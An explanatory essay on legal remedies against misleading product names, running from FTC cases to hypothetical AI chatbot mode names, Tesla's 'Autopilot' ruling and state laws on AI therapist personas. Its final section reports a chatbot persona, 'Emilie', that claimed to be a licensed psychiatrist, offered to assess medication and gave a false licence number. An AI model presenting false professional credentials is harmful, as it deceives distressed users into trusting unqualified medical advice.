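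A year later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.*, the Court let the FTC make companies drop a misleading name. Lumber companies on the Pacific coast were selling ponderosa pine, a yellow pine, as "California white pine". Real white pine was more durable and cost more, and some architects and builders who ordered it got ponderosa without knowing. The companies argued that ponderosa was almost as good, that they had chosen the name honestly more than thirty years earlier, and that a federal standards bureau had included it in a list of commercial names.

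Justice Cardozo rejected all of these arguments. The bureau's list was only advisory, and there was no sign that the bureau had compared ponderosa with the eastern white pines. A buyer who orders one thing and receives another is wronged even if the substitute is cheaper or just as good. The name's age did not justify keeping it either, because a name that caused little confusion in local markets could cause a great deal once sales spread east. The Court let the FTC make the sellers drop the word "white".

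The point about new markets applies to AI tools that start with specialists. Programmers who type "--yolo" probably understand roughly what they are turning off. If a company put the same word on a button in an app for the general public, the word's record of not confusing programmers would be weak evidence that the public understood it.

*Jacob Siegel* concerned a coat called "Alpacuna", made of alpaca, mohair, wool and cotton. The FTC found that the name led many buyers to expect vicuna, a rare and expensive fleece, and banned "Alpacuna" and any other word that suggested "vicuna". The Supreme Court sent the case back because the FTC seemed not to have considered a qualifier. The Court left open whether a qualifier would be enough, but held that the FTC must consider the possibility before banning a name, and that judges should then give the FTC's expert opinion great weight. Judge Washington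 (1959) later recounted in *Elliot Knitwear, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that, on reconsideration, the FTC allowed "Alpacuna" wherever a clear list of the coat's materials appeared next to it.

The FTC explained its approach more fully in 1953, when it considered Country Tweeds' "Kashmoor" coats, which contained no cashmere. The FTC reasoned that adding "contains no cashmere" to the name "Cashmere" would only confuse people, so a company that used the real word would have to drop it. But it reasoned that buyers who saw "Kashmoor" with the same qualifier would understand that the coat imitated cashmere. Country Tweeds could therefore keep the name if it added the qualifier.

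*Elliot Knitwear* concerned "Cashmora" sweaters, which were 30% angora and 70% lambswool and cost about a third as much as cashmere. The label stated the fibre content in much smaller letters than the name. With only the label as evidence, the FTC ordered the company to stop using the name on sweaters without a substantial amount of cashmere. The appeals court set the order aside and sent the case back. The court accepted that "Cashmora" alone might well be deceptive, but wanted evidence that the label as a whole misled people. If it did, adding "contains no cashmere" might be enough to correct it.

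### The contradiction rule

Under these cases, the FTC normally requires a qualifier, but it can make the company drop the name if a qualifier would flatly contradict it. The table gives some lesser-known examples, mostly from Washington's footnotes.

| Name | What buyers might wrongly believe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Havana Counts" cigars | That they contained Cuban tobacco | Name removed |
| "Duraleather" | That it was real leather | Name removed |
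| "Army and Navy Trading Company" | That most of its goods were army and navy goods | Name removed, with minor exceptions |
| "Kashmoor" dresses (1938) | That they contained cashmere | Name removed |
| "Satinized" cotton | That it contained silk | Kept, with words such as "A Cotton Fabric" |
| "Bear Mill Manufacturing" | That the company made its own textiles | Kept, with "Converters, Not Manufacturers of Textiles" |

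The name "Bear Mill Manufacturing" survived with the qualifier "Not Manufacturers", although the two seem to contradict each other. "Kashmoor" was unacceptable on dresses in 1938 but acceptable on coats in 1953. *United States Navy Magazine*, a privately owned publication, proposed adding the words "Not owned by the Government", which do not obviously contradict its title. Judge Miller (1953), in *United States Navy Weekly, Inc. et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, nevertheless upheld an order to drop the title, because the FTC had concluded that no explanation would correct the false impression of an official link.

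Deference to the FTC probably explains some of this. Courts ask whether the FTC made a reasonable choice of remedy, so a judge may uphold an order to drop a name even if he or she would not have issued it. A company's chances of keeping its name therefore depend partly on whether the FTC has considered a qualifier and explained why it would fail.

None of these opinions relied on a test of whether shoppers noticed or understood the qualifier. The judges mostly asked whether the words made sense together. That can identify a confusing label, but it can't show whether a clear one corrects the false belief. As with private browsing, users may keep that belief despite the explanation.

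Courts prefer qualifiers because trade names are valuable business assets, but that reason is weaker for most AI modes. The Nashville flour companies had used some of their names for decades and sold their entire output under them. A company that renames one setting in a chatbot keeps the chatbot's name and most of the goodwill. The FTC would still have to look for a milder remedy, but a court might be less reluctant to let it order the company to drop the setting's name.

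### Six months, ABS and organic

Three later cases involved clearer falsehoods. Continental Wax sold "Six Month Floor Wax". In a laboratory test the company paid for, more than 96% of the wax had worn off after people walked over the floor 40,000 times. At the report's estimate of 600 passes a day in an average home, that is about 66 days of wear, roughly a third of the advertised six months.

Judge Waterman (1964), in *Continental Wax Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld the order to remove "six months" from the name. (Mudge and colleagues recall the banned word as "wax", but in the opinion it is "six months".) Waterman explained that a qualifier usually works when a name is ambiguous, because it tells buyers which meaning is true, but adding one to a clearly false name makes the label ambiguous. "Six Month Floor Wax — Will not last and be effective for six months" would leave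 buyers unsure which half to believe. He had little sympathy for the company's loss of the trade name, since much of its value came from misleading people.

The second case concerned a brake accessory called "ABS/Trax". Drivers know "ABS" as short for antilock braking systems, which sense when a wheel is about to lock and reduce the brake pressure. This device was a flexible membrane in a metal housing that took in some brake fluid during a hard stop, and it had no sensors. In government tests, wheels still locked, and in some runs the car took up to 20% longer to stop with the device than without it.

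Anthony (1998), writing for the Commission, used no consumer survey to establish what "ABS" meant to the public. Carmakers used the letters in advertisements without explaining them, and people used them when they contacted the road-safety agency. The public associated the letters with that meaning so strongly that a qualifier would contradict the name and confuse buyers. Anthony was particularly concerned that drivers could believe the device made their cars safer when it made them less safe.

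The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of Automotive Breakthrough Sciences, Inc* (1998), prohibited the companies from using "ABS" in the name or trademark of the device or any substantially similar product. It also prohibited them from implying in any other way that the device was an antilock system, so they could not switch to a new name with the same meaning. They also had to write to past buyers, who might have continued to trust the device if it had only been renamed.

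Truly Organic had sold bath bombs and soaps with no organic ingredients and had put its own name on another company's organic certificate. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2019) barred the company from misrepresenting a product as organic, "including through use of a product name", and entered a judgment for $1,764,451. The order did not specify or expressly require a replacement name, but the company dropped "Organic" and carried on as "Truly", according to HBW Insight's *Truly Organic Defines Irony With $1.76m Fraud Settlement With FTC*.

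Some of these orders let the company change either the name or the product. Truly Organic could have kept its name by selling organic products. Continental Wax could state any period its wax really lasted, and Elliot Knitwear could have used "Cashmora" on sweaters with enough cashmere. An order against a misleading name such as "Kids Mode" could give the company the same choice.

### The advertising industry's own record

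Many disputes over names never reach the FTC. Companies can challenge a competitor's advertising before the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, which recommends changes and can refer a case to the FTC.

Mudge, who advises advertisers, informally counted about 60 such cases since the late 1990s in which the challenger wanted a product name changed. The Division recommended some change in about a quarter of them, the cases in which it found the name expressly false. If a name is open to more than one interpretation, the Division normally recommends a change only when the challenger has good survey evidence that consumers are confused.

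That quarter is not a reliable estimate of how often a challenge to an AI mode's name would succeed. Mudge left out a few cases in which the Division accepted a challenger's survey as evidence of confusion. She also left out words that the Division considered product descriptions, which don't get the special protection that trade names do. Labels such as "Safe Mode" might well fall into that group. Companies may also challenge only the worst names because they know a competitor could challenge theirs next.

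The Division's individual decisions show that a number or a plain factual word in a name is much easier to challenge than a boast. The Division recommended removing "sugar" from "RxSugar" because the product was not sugar, but accepted "Rx" because it did not clearly convey that the product was a drug. It objected to "2X" on a spray paint because the company had not shown that the paint covered twice as much. It accepted "Never Stick" for a pan and "Odor Block" for bin bags because it thought buyers would recognise the exaggeration.

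The Division and the FTC do not always agree. The Division recommended a new name for "Fungi-Nail" because the company could not show that the product treated nail fungus. The FTC let the company keep the name after it promised significant changes to its labels and advertising. Mudge cautions that this is a single example.

### What the FTC has done about AI names

The FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to rename an AI product or mode in 2025 or 2026. Its AI cases have mostly been about claims of what a product can do or how much money it will earn. The closest case to one about a name is the FTC's 2024 action against DoNotPay, described in BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot's work matched that of a licensed lawyer. That was a slogan, but the same reasoning would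 easily apply to a persona called "Robot Lawyer".

The FTC filed three cases over AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Workado advertised its tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text, but the FTC put the figure at 53%, according to Benesch, another law firm. Air AI settled over claims about business growth, earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reported an $18 million judgment, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

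In May, DLA Piper (2026) described another action, against the media company CMG. The proposed orders forbid misrepresenting the features of its marketing services and its use of people's voice data, among other things. The trade site Everything-PR (2026) reported that the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July and took comments until the end of that month. Given these priorities, the FTC would probably be more interested in a mode name that exaggerates accuracy or safety than in one that advertises sexual content.

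### Three mode names under the test

No agency or court has applied this test to the following names, so this analysis is not settled law. Suppose each one belongs to a mode in a general-purpose chatbot.

The name "Spicy", for a mode that generates nudity, plainly implies racier content than usual, which is true. The FTC would have to show that a significant minority of reasonable users also take it to mean that the content stops short of nudity. The word is vague enough that the FTC would probably need a survey with a comparison group. If, hypothetically, 30% of people expected no nudity from "Spicy" and 25% expected none from the same button marked "Mode B", the name would account for only about 5 percentage points. The FTC would also consider the surrounding screens. Grok's users had to turn on "NSFW mode" before they could see "Spicy", which makes it less likely that they expected no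 nudity.

If the survey showed that "Spicy" misled enough people, the claim would probably be material, since some of them would have avoided the mode had they known. But the remedy would almost certainly be a qualifier. "Spicy: includes nudity" makes sense, just as "Kashmoor — contains no cashmere" did, so the FTC would have no reason under the contradiction rule to remove the word.

The FTC could much more easily challenge a hypothetical "Safe Mode" that blocks only one in ten explicit requests. On a chatbot's settings page, a reasonable parent would take the name to mean that the mode blocks most harmful content, even though "safe" can refer to many things and some computer users know "safe mode" as a way of starting a faulty machine. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material. Parents also can't easily check how often a filter fails, so they have to rely on the name, much as drivers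 relied on "ABS".

If a "Safe Mode" blocks little harmful content, a qualifier would not help, because "Safe Mode: blocks little harmful content" is as confusing as a six-month wax that doesn't last six months. The FTC could make the company drop "Safe" or allow the word only if the company fixed the filter. A qualifier could work if the mode reliably blocks sexual content but ignores violence, because the name is then incomplete rather than false. "Safe Mode: filters sexual content only" would tell parents what they need to know. Real product names will often be incomplete in this way, as Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" arguably is.

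"Uncensored" is accurate if the mode refuses almost nothing, and deception law then gives the FTC little basis for challenging the name. If the mode still refuses many lawful requests, the name is misleading because it overstates how permissive the mode is. Someone who bought a subscription to get the mode could reasonably complain, and some of Grok's customers have complained to the FTC about limits they didn't expect. The company might reply that nobody takes "Uncensored" literally, just as nobody expects a "Never Stick" pan never to stick. That defence would be stronger for a mode that refuses only instructions for serious crimes than for one that refuses ordinary swearing. "Uncensored, with some limits" would probably be an adequate qualifier for the first mode but not the second.

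"Uncensored" could also imply that the mode's answers are more truthful, because some users may believe the default mode hides things from them. If the mode makes at least as many mistakes as the default, that implied claim is false, and it is clearly material to anyone who asks about medicine or politics. The FTC would again need a survey, because the name makes no direct claim about accuracy.

### Exaggeration and accurate temptation

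The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and it seldom brings cases over subjective claims, such as those about taste or feel. The name "Unhinged" benefits from both exceptions. But the defence that a name is a joke can fail. The FTC once rejected the argument that "electronic miracle" was harmless exaggeration for a television antenna, because the company's other inflated claims made people take the phrase more seriously. A word about taste can also imply a fact, as "light" did on cigarettes. Despite its disclaimer, the name "Not a Therapist" may still mislead people if the persona otherwise behaves like a therapist.

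An accurate but enticing name isn't deceptive, because it creates no false belief. An "Explicit, 18+" label might attract teenagers, but a 14-year-old who opens the mode expecting explicit content and finds it has not been deceived.

An accurate name can still be part of a deceptive omission. Suppose an "Explicit" mode also stops showing helpline messages to distressed users. If the name and the surrounding screens lead people to believe that only the sexual content has changed, the company may have to disclose that the messages stop too. The FTC does not treat every omission of a useful fact as deceptive, so it would need to show that users expect the messages to continue. The natural remedy would be for the company to keep the name and add a sentence saying that the mode doesn't show helpline messages.

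### When the unfairness power might apply

The FTC can also act against unfair practices that deceive nobody. The FTC (1980) set three conditions, and a later FTC speech recounts that Congress wrote the same cost-benefit approach into law in 1994. The practice must cause substantial injury, consumers must not reasonably be able to avoid it, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. Health and safety risks can qualify, and so can a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't qualify, and offence to some people's tastes or beliefs doesn't either, so the FTC could not ban the name "Spicy" as unfair simply because many people find it vulgar.

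An accurate and enticing name would rarely meet these conditions for adults, because they can avoid the mode by leaving it off and the name helps them decide. Removing "Explicit" might increase the injury, because more people would encounter the content by accident.

The case is stronger if a company promotes an explicit mode in ways that appeal to children and puts it behind an age gate that accepts any birth year. Children are less able to judge the risk, and their parents may not know about the mode. In 1973, the FTC settled a loosely similar case over free razor blade samples that small children could get hold of. The problem was how the company distributed the blades, not what it called them. An unfairness case against an AI mode would probably also focus on access, with the enticing name as evidence that the company expected children to be interested. The likely remedy would be a better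 age check, which is a conduct rule.

To act against the name itself, the FTC would have to show that the name adds substantially to the injury. The forbidden fruit studies did not measure any such harm. An order against an accurate name would also face constitutional objections. Under its current approach, the FTC is even less likely to bring such a case. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, and observed that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". A company could make a similar argument for a permissive mode that adults use lawfully.

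## What do "Autopilot" and "Mad Max" show about naming a car's driving modes?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has made Tesla give up a name, which the FTC apparently has not done with any AI product. Tesla stopped marketing "Autopilot" in the state in early 2026, after a judge found that the word misled buyers. It kept "Full Self-Driving", which the judge had criticised more harshly, because it had already added the word "Supervised". Tesla's "Mad Max" setting raises a different problem, since its name is a fairly accurate warning of how the car will drive.

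### From accusation to deadline

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 automation, which means they can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that then or when the DMV issued its decision.

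The DMV first accused Tesla of false advertising in 2022, though its own release gives November 2023, which is probably the date of an amended version. The Drive reported at the time that the DMV also objected to a second website claim, that the driver only had to get in and tell the car where to go. Because the case covered these claims as well as the names, nobody can be sure how a case about the names alone would have ended.

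California also adopted a naming rule in 2022, partly because of Tesla. It bars companies from giving a driver-assistance feature a name or description that would lead a reasonable person to believe the vehicle drives itself, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*. Whether a name is allowed depends on what the car can do, so a company could presumably use "Self-Driving" for a car that needed no driver.

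Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, heard the case over five days in July 2025 and in November proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days. *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, who thought the threat to sales would be enough to make Tesla comply. An AI company needs no similar licence to offer a chatbot in California, so an agency enforcing a naming rule against one would need some other penalty.

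### One ambiguous name and one false name

Cox wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some ability to deny the misleading meaning, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. She did not find the name "unambiguously false", but she thought a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot didn't need the driver's constant attention. Tesla had long maintained that the word referred to aircraft systems, which do much of the flying while a pilot stays in charge. That description of aircraft systems is fair, but most car buyers have never flown a plane.

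Cox found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. That defence worked for the "Never Stick" pan, but it is much weaker here. Some companies operate cars without drivers, so a buyer could reasonably believe that Tesla sold one, and Tesla repeated the claim in ordinary sentences on its website. Tesla answered that those sentences described its future plans, but Cox pointed out that they were in the present tense.

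Tesla's main defence was that it had told buyers to supervise the car. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla made the same argument in a later court filing, citing repeated notices to buyers. According to Trellis, the DMV answered that disclaimers elsewhere do not excuse a misleading name in a prominent place.

Both sides have a point, because the notices helped drivers more than buyers. Each time drivers turned on Autopilot, they saw a message behind the steering wheel telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. But that warning came too late for anyone who had already bought a car thinking it would drive itself.

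The consumer evidence included surveys that asked people who had seen Tesla's marketing whether the cars could drive themselves. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. The article is openly hostile to Tesla and doesn't give the poll's questions or sample size. If the figure is right, it would probably count as a "significant minority" under the FTC's test. As with "Spicy", though, only a comparison with a neutral name would show how much of the confusion the names caused.

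### Why "Full Self-Driving" survived

In the FTC's cases, an ambiguous name usually gets a qualifier and a clearly false one must be dropped. The reverse happened in California, where the ambiguous "Autopilot" disappeared and the name Cox considered plainly false stayed with a qualifier.

The DMV's deadline covered only "Autopilot", and the main reason seems to be that Tesla had not yet changed that name. Before the hearing, it had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the California DMV accepted that the new wording clarified the need for supervision. That enforcement decision under California law is much weaker support for the "Supervised" qualifier than a finding that buyers understand it.

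It is less clear whether Tesla could have kept "Autopilot" the same way. In December, the DMV asked Tesla to "take action regarding its use" of the term, which might have allowed "Autopilot (Supervised)". But Gordon told reporters that Tesla would have to rebrand the feature, and in February the DMV described the required action as dropping the word from marketing.

Whether "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving" depends on what people think "self-driving" means. According to WardsAuto, the DMV's position is that the average consumer takes it to mean full autonomy. If so, "Supervised" contradicts the name, as a qualifier would have contradicted "Six Month Floor Wax". But "self-driving" could also mean that the car does all the steering, braking and turning. In that case, "Supervised" completes the description by adding that a person remains responsible for stepping in, as an instructor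 does when a learner does all the driving.

Cox found the unqualified name unambiguously false, which fits the first meaning better. If that finding is right, the qualifier contradicts the name, and the FTC would have a reasonable case for removing at least "Full". The Supreme Court let the FTC remove only "white" from "California white pine", and a similar order here would leave "Self-Driving (Supervised)". That name might still mislead some people, but it implies less automation.

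Even if drivers understand the qualifier "Supervised", it may not tell them enough. A manager can supervise staff without watching them all day, but a Tesla driver must watch the road continuously. Someone could know that the car needs supervision and still think it was safe to read a text message. Calling a coding agent's mode "Autonomous (Reviewed)" would create a similar problem, because users might not know whether to review each command before it runs or only the finished work. To test "Supervised", researchers could show drivers the name with and without it, then ask how long they could safely look away from the road.

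### What Tesla did next

Tesla ended Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It also stopped including Autosteer, the function that steers the car within its lane, on new Model 3 and Model Y cars. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* points out that the DMV had not required this, since its complaint was about marketing. When Tesla removed Autosteer from some cheaper models in 2025, a spokesperson reportedly said the aim was to move more buyers to Full Self-Driving.

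Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time payment of $8,000 and offered it only as a $99 monthly subscription. With both changes, customers who want a new Tesla to steer itself may now have to subscribe to the product with the more misleading name. The DMV didn't intend this, and Tesla may have had commercial reasons for the changes anyway, but a regulator of AI modes should expect similar responses. If an agency objected to the name "Kids Mode", a company might find it cheaper to remove the mode than to rename or improve it, and parents would lose whatever protection it provided.

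A plainer name was available. In March 2025, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China, according to Stumpf.

Tesla complied with the DMV's order, but *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company asked a Los Angeles court to vacate it. In the complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla argued that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. It objected that the agency had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied on a law professor. It also noted that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

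In a separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers, a federal appeals court in October threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did so because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

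That decision suggests that it should be easier to prove that buyers saw a claim when the claim is in the product's name. Nearly everyone who bought "Full Self-Driving" must have seen those words, while many may never have read a particular sentence on the website. The decision did not settle whether the names were misleading.

### What drivers infer from five names

The best-known evidence on these names comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US car insurers. It asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought they could safely do while using a driver-assistance system, identified by name. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) lists the five names: Tesla's "Autopilot", Audi and Acura's "Traffic Jam Assist", Cadillac's "Super Cruise", BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus" and Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". All five were Level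 2 systems. The institute's Eric Teoh published the full analysis in 2020.

Of the people asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it was safe to take both hands off the wheel while using it. The highest figure for any other name was 33%, for "ProPILOT Assist", Digital Trends reported. That gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points even if only 400 people had answered about each name. About 6% thought they could nap while using "Autopilot".

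This difference is much clearer than the one Dorsch and Deroy found between "trustworthy" and "reliable" car AI. The survey also found that names can fail to convey what a system can do. Cadillac's "Super Cruise" scored lower than "Autopilot", even though it allowed hands-free driving in the right conditions.

However, "Autopilot" was already famous in 2019. Some respondents had probably seen news stories or videos of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel, so their answers reflected the product's reputation as well as the word. The name might have a smaller effect if a new company used it for an unknown car. Testing an invented name with a similar meaning would better separate the word's effect from Tesla's reputation.

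Tesla objected that the survey did not represent people who owned its cars or had used Autopilot. That is a good reason not to use the 48% figure to estimate how many Tesla drivers are confused. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about advertising, because shoppers see the name before they have used the car.

Korosec (2016), in *Tesla to Germany*, describes an online survey of 675 German Tesla owners, which Tesla published after German regulators called "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla reported that 98% said they understood that the driver must keep control, and 7% said the name had made them believe the car was fully autonomous. But the survey asked about the name last, after earlier questions had told respondents that they must maintain control and had quoted the warning message, so some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. The 7% is probably too low even for owners, who may well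 be less confused than the general public.

### From beliefs to driving

A later survey by the same institute suggests that the product itself can matter more than the name. Futurism reported that 53% of people who used Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 12% of those who used ProPILOT Assist. In the earlier survey, among people who had only heard the names, "ProPILOT Assist" scored at least as high as "Super Cruise". The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap among users probably comes from Cadillac's hands-free design or the kind of person who buys a Cadillac.

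Stronger evidence on behaviour comes from a 2020 experiment in which people used the same driver-assistance system under two invented names. Fortune (2020) reported that drivers told it was "AutonoDrive" spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel than those told it was "DriveAssist". The "AutonoDrive" group was also much more likely to need more than five seconds to respond when alerted to take control. At motorway speed, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds.

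The groups also received different briefings, one emphasising what the system could do and the other its limits. The experiment therefore shows that a name and a description together can affect how people drive, but a regulator can't tell from it what changing the name alone would achieve. The combined effect is still useful to know because companies usually supply both.

No study seems to have linked a system's name to crash rates, and individual crashes can't establish the connection. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019) describes a fatal crash in Florida in which Autopilot was on and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for eight seconds. The name may have made him overconfident, but weeks of trouble-free driving may have done the same. Comparing crash rates between brands would not isolate the name's effect, because their cars,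 drivers and monitoring systems differ too.

Renaming a system without changing its software would give researchers a much better test of the name's effect. They could compare how often drivers took their hands off the wheel or ignored a warning before and after the change. Tesla's response to the DMV ruled out that comparison on new cars because the company removed Autosteer along with the name.

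### A name that advertises risk

"Mad Max" is a setting within Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla introduced it in October 2025 as faster and more willing to change lanes than its "Hurry" setting. The name comes from a series of films full of violent car chases, and it doesn't indicate whether the car needs a driver. People who select it expect aggressive driving, and by most accounts they get it, so a milder name such as "Brisk" would be more likely to mislead them.

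An accurate name protects the person who picks the setting, but not a cyclist in the next lane. Deception law offers little help against an accurate name, so the obvious remedy is a conduct rule that limits how fast the car may go and how closely it may cut in. Traffic law already contains many such limits.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, responded within weeks. After reports that cars in this setting were speeding and rolling through stop signs, it said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. It is unclear whether the inquiry led to anything.

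The name "Mad Max" probably helped the story spread, but the car's behaviour seems to have mattered more to NHTSA. Tesla had used the name since 2018 for its most aggressive lane-changing option, apparently without a similar reaction. By the time the name returned, the agency had more serious concerns about Full Self-Driving as a whole. In October 2025, it opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after connecting the system to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Electrek reports that the investigation focuses on cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes.

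The name could still make the roads more dangerous if it attracts drivers who enjoy speeding, or makes speeding feel like part of a game. Tesla could find out by calling the same setting "Mad Max" for some drivers and "Fastest" for others, then recording how often each group chose it and how often they intervened to slow the car. If the name raised use substantially, that would be a safety reason to change it, even though it is accurate. But drivers who wanted to go fast could still choose "Fastest", so a limit on the car's speed would be a more reliable fix.

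NHTSA has since faced a complaint about speed that has no evident connection to the name. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition about Tesla's driverless taxi service, which the agency estimated at about 1,000 vehicles. Speeding in a school zone endangers children regardless of what Tesla calls the setting.

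## What do names such as "therapist", "adult mode" and "for Teens" promise?

Some names suggest a status, such as a professional qualification ("therapist") or suitability for an age group ("for Teens"). A state can check a claimed licence against its register in minutes, and it will find that no chatbot has one, but there is no register of products that suit teenagers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the company and its main critic judged the product by different standards and disagreed about whether it delivered what was promised.

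### The titles California reserves

California protects patients partly by reserving certain words and initials for people who have shown they are competent, as the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) has applied those restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers reserved terms in a product's advertising or "functionality", which presumably includes what a chatbot writes as well as what the company calls it.

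AB 489 relies on existing licensing laws instead of its own list of banned words. Those laws restrict titles such as "doctor" and "psychologist" and often cover other terms that imply a licence. A separate provision bars any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The bill's author said people should be able to trust that a "nurse advice" chat box has a licensed nurse behind it.

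A name can satisfy one of these provisions and break the other. If a company openly presents a persona called "Dr. Ada" as an AI, users would not think a human was typing, so the name might satisfy the provision about humans, but "Dr." could still break the rule on reserved terms. The word "therapist" is harder to classify because it is only part of a licensed title such as "marriage and family therapist". A licensing board would probably have to argue that the word implies a licence when used for a mental health persona.

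The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that repeats one in thousands of conversations could create a large liability. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* also mentions cease-and-desist letters and citations, and says investigators may examine chatbots as well as websites and advertisements.

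It may not be obvious which board should act against a persona called "Therapist". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2025) noted that jurisdiction belongs to the "applicable" licensing board, but several boards could qualify. The psychology board's advisory is also inconsistent about its reach. One passage covers any business, while another covers people and entities the board regulates, which would leave out most AI companies. AB 489 itself clearly covers developers. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the Medical Board of California planned modest first steps, including a newsletter item and a new enforcement code. It is unclear whether any board has used the law against a chatbot company.

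California already prohibited false advertising and false claims to a qualification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) acknowledged this and said the bill would make it "crystal clear" that such laws apply to AI. The committee knew of no opposition, and the Assembly had passed the bill 79 to 0.

The new law probably helps most by making violations easier to prove. The FTC might need a survey of what consumers think an ambiguous name such as "Spicy" means before it can act against it. A board that finds "psychologist" on a chatbot is unlikely to need one, because the state has already reserved that term.

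### Laws in Nevada and Illinois

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, has a more explicit naming rule. An AI company may not indicate that its system, or any avatar or feature of it, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or describe it with another common term for a mental health provider. A separate conduct rule bars companies from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000.

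Illinois mainly regulates conduct. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, so a company can't offer therapy from an AI system alone. Professionals can still use AI for administrative work. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Wording matters in some cases, because the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

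The table shows how the three laws would probably apply to four versions of one mental health persona. These are judgments, and a court might disagree.

| Persona | California | Nevada | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therapist" | Barred if the name implies a licence | Barred | Depends on whether it offers therapy |
| "Unlicensed Therapist" | Harder to bar, since it denies the licence | Probably barred, since it still claims to be a therapist | Depends on whether it offers therapy |
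| "Not a Therapist" | Name probably allowed | Name probably allowed | Depends on whether it offers therapy |
| "Emilie", who claims a medical licence in conversation | Barred | Barred | Depends on whether it offers therapy |

A company can't avoid the Illinois law just by renaming a persona, but a ban on AI therapy could remove useful products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) cites Dartmouth College's 210-person trial of the chatbot Therabot. Depression symptoms fell by 51% among people who used it, though some users might have improved without it. A naming rule would leave such a product available under an accurate description.

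### A psychiatrist named Emilie

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters. The suit is the most direct legal test of a doctor persona, though the persona's name contained no title. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found many characters, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026).

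One of them was "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Michigan Public (2026) relayed the state's account of the conversation. The investigator described feeling sad and empty, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was within its remit "as a Doctor". It also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London and to be licensed in the UK and Pennsylvania, and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

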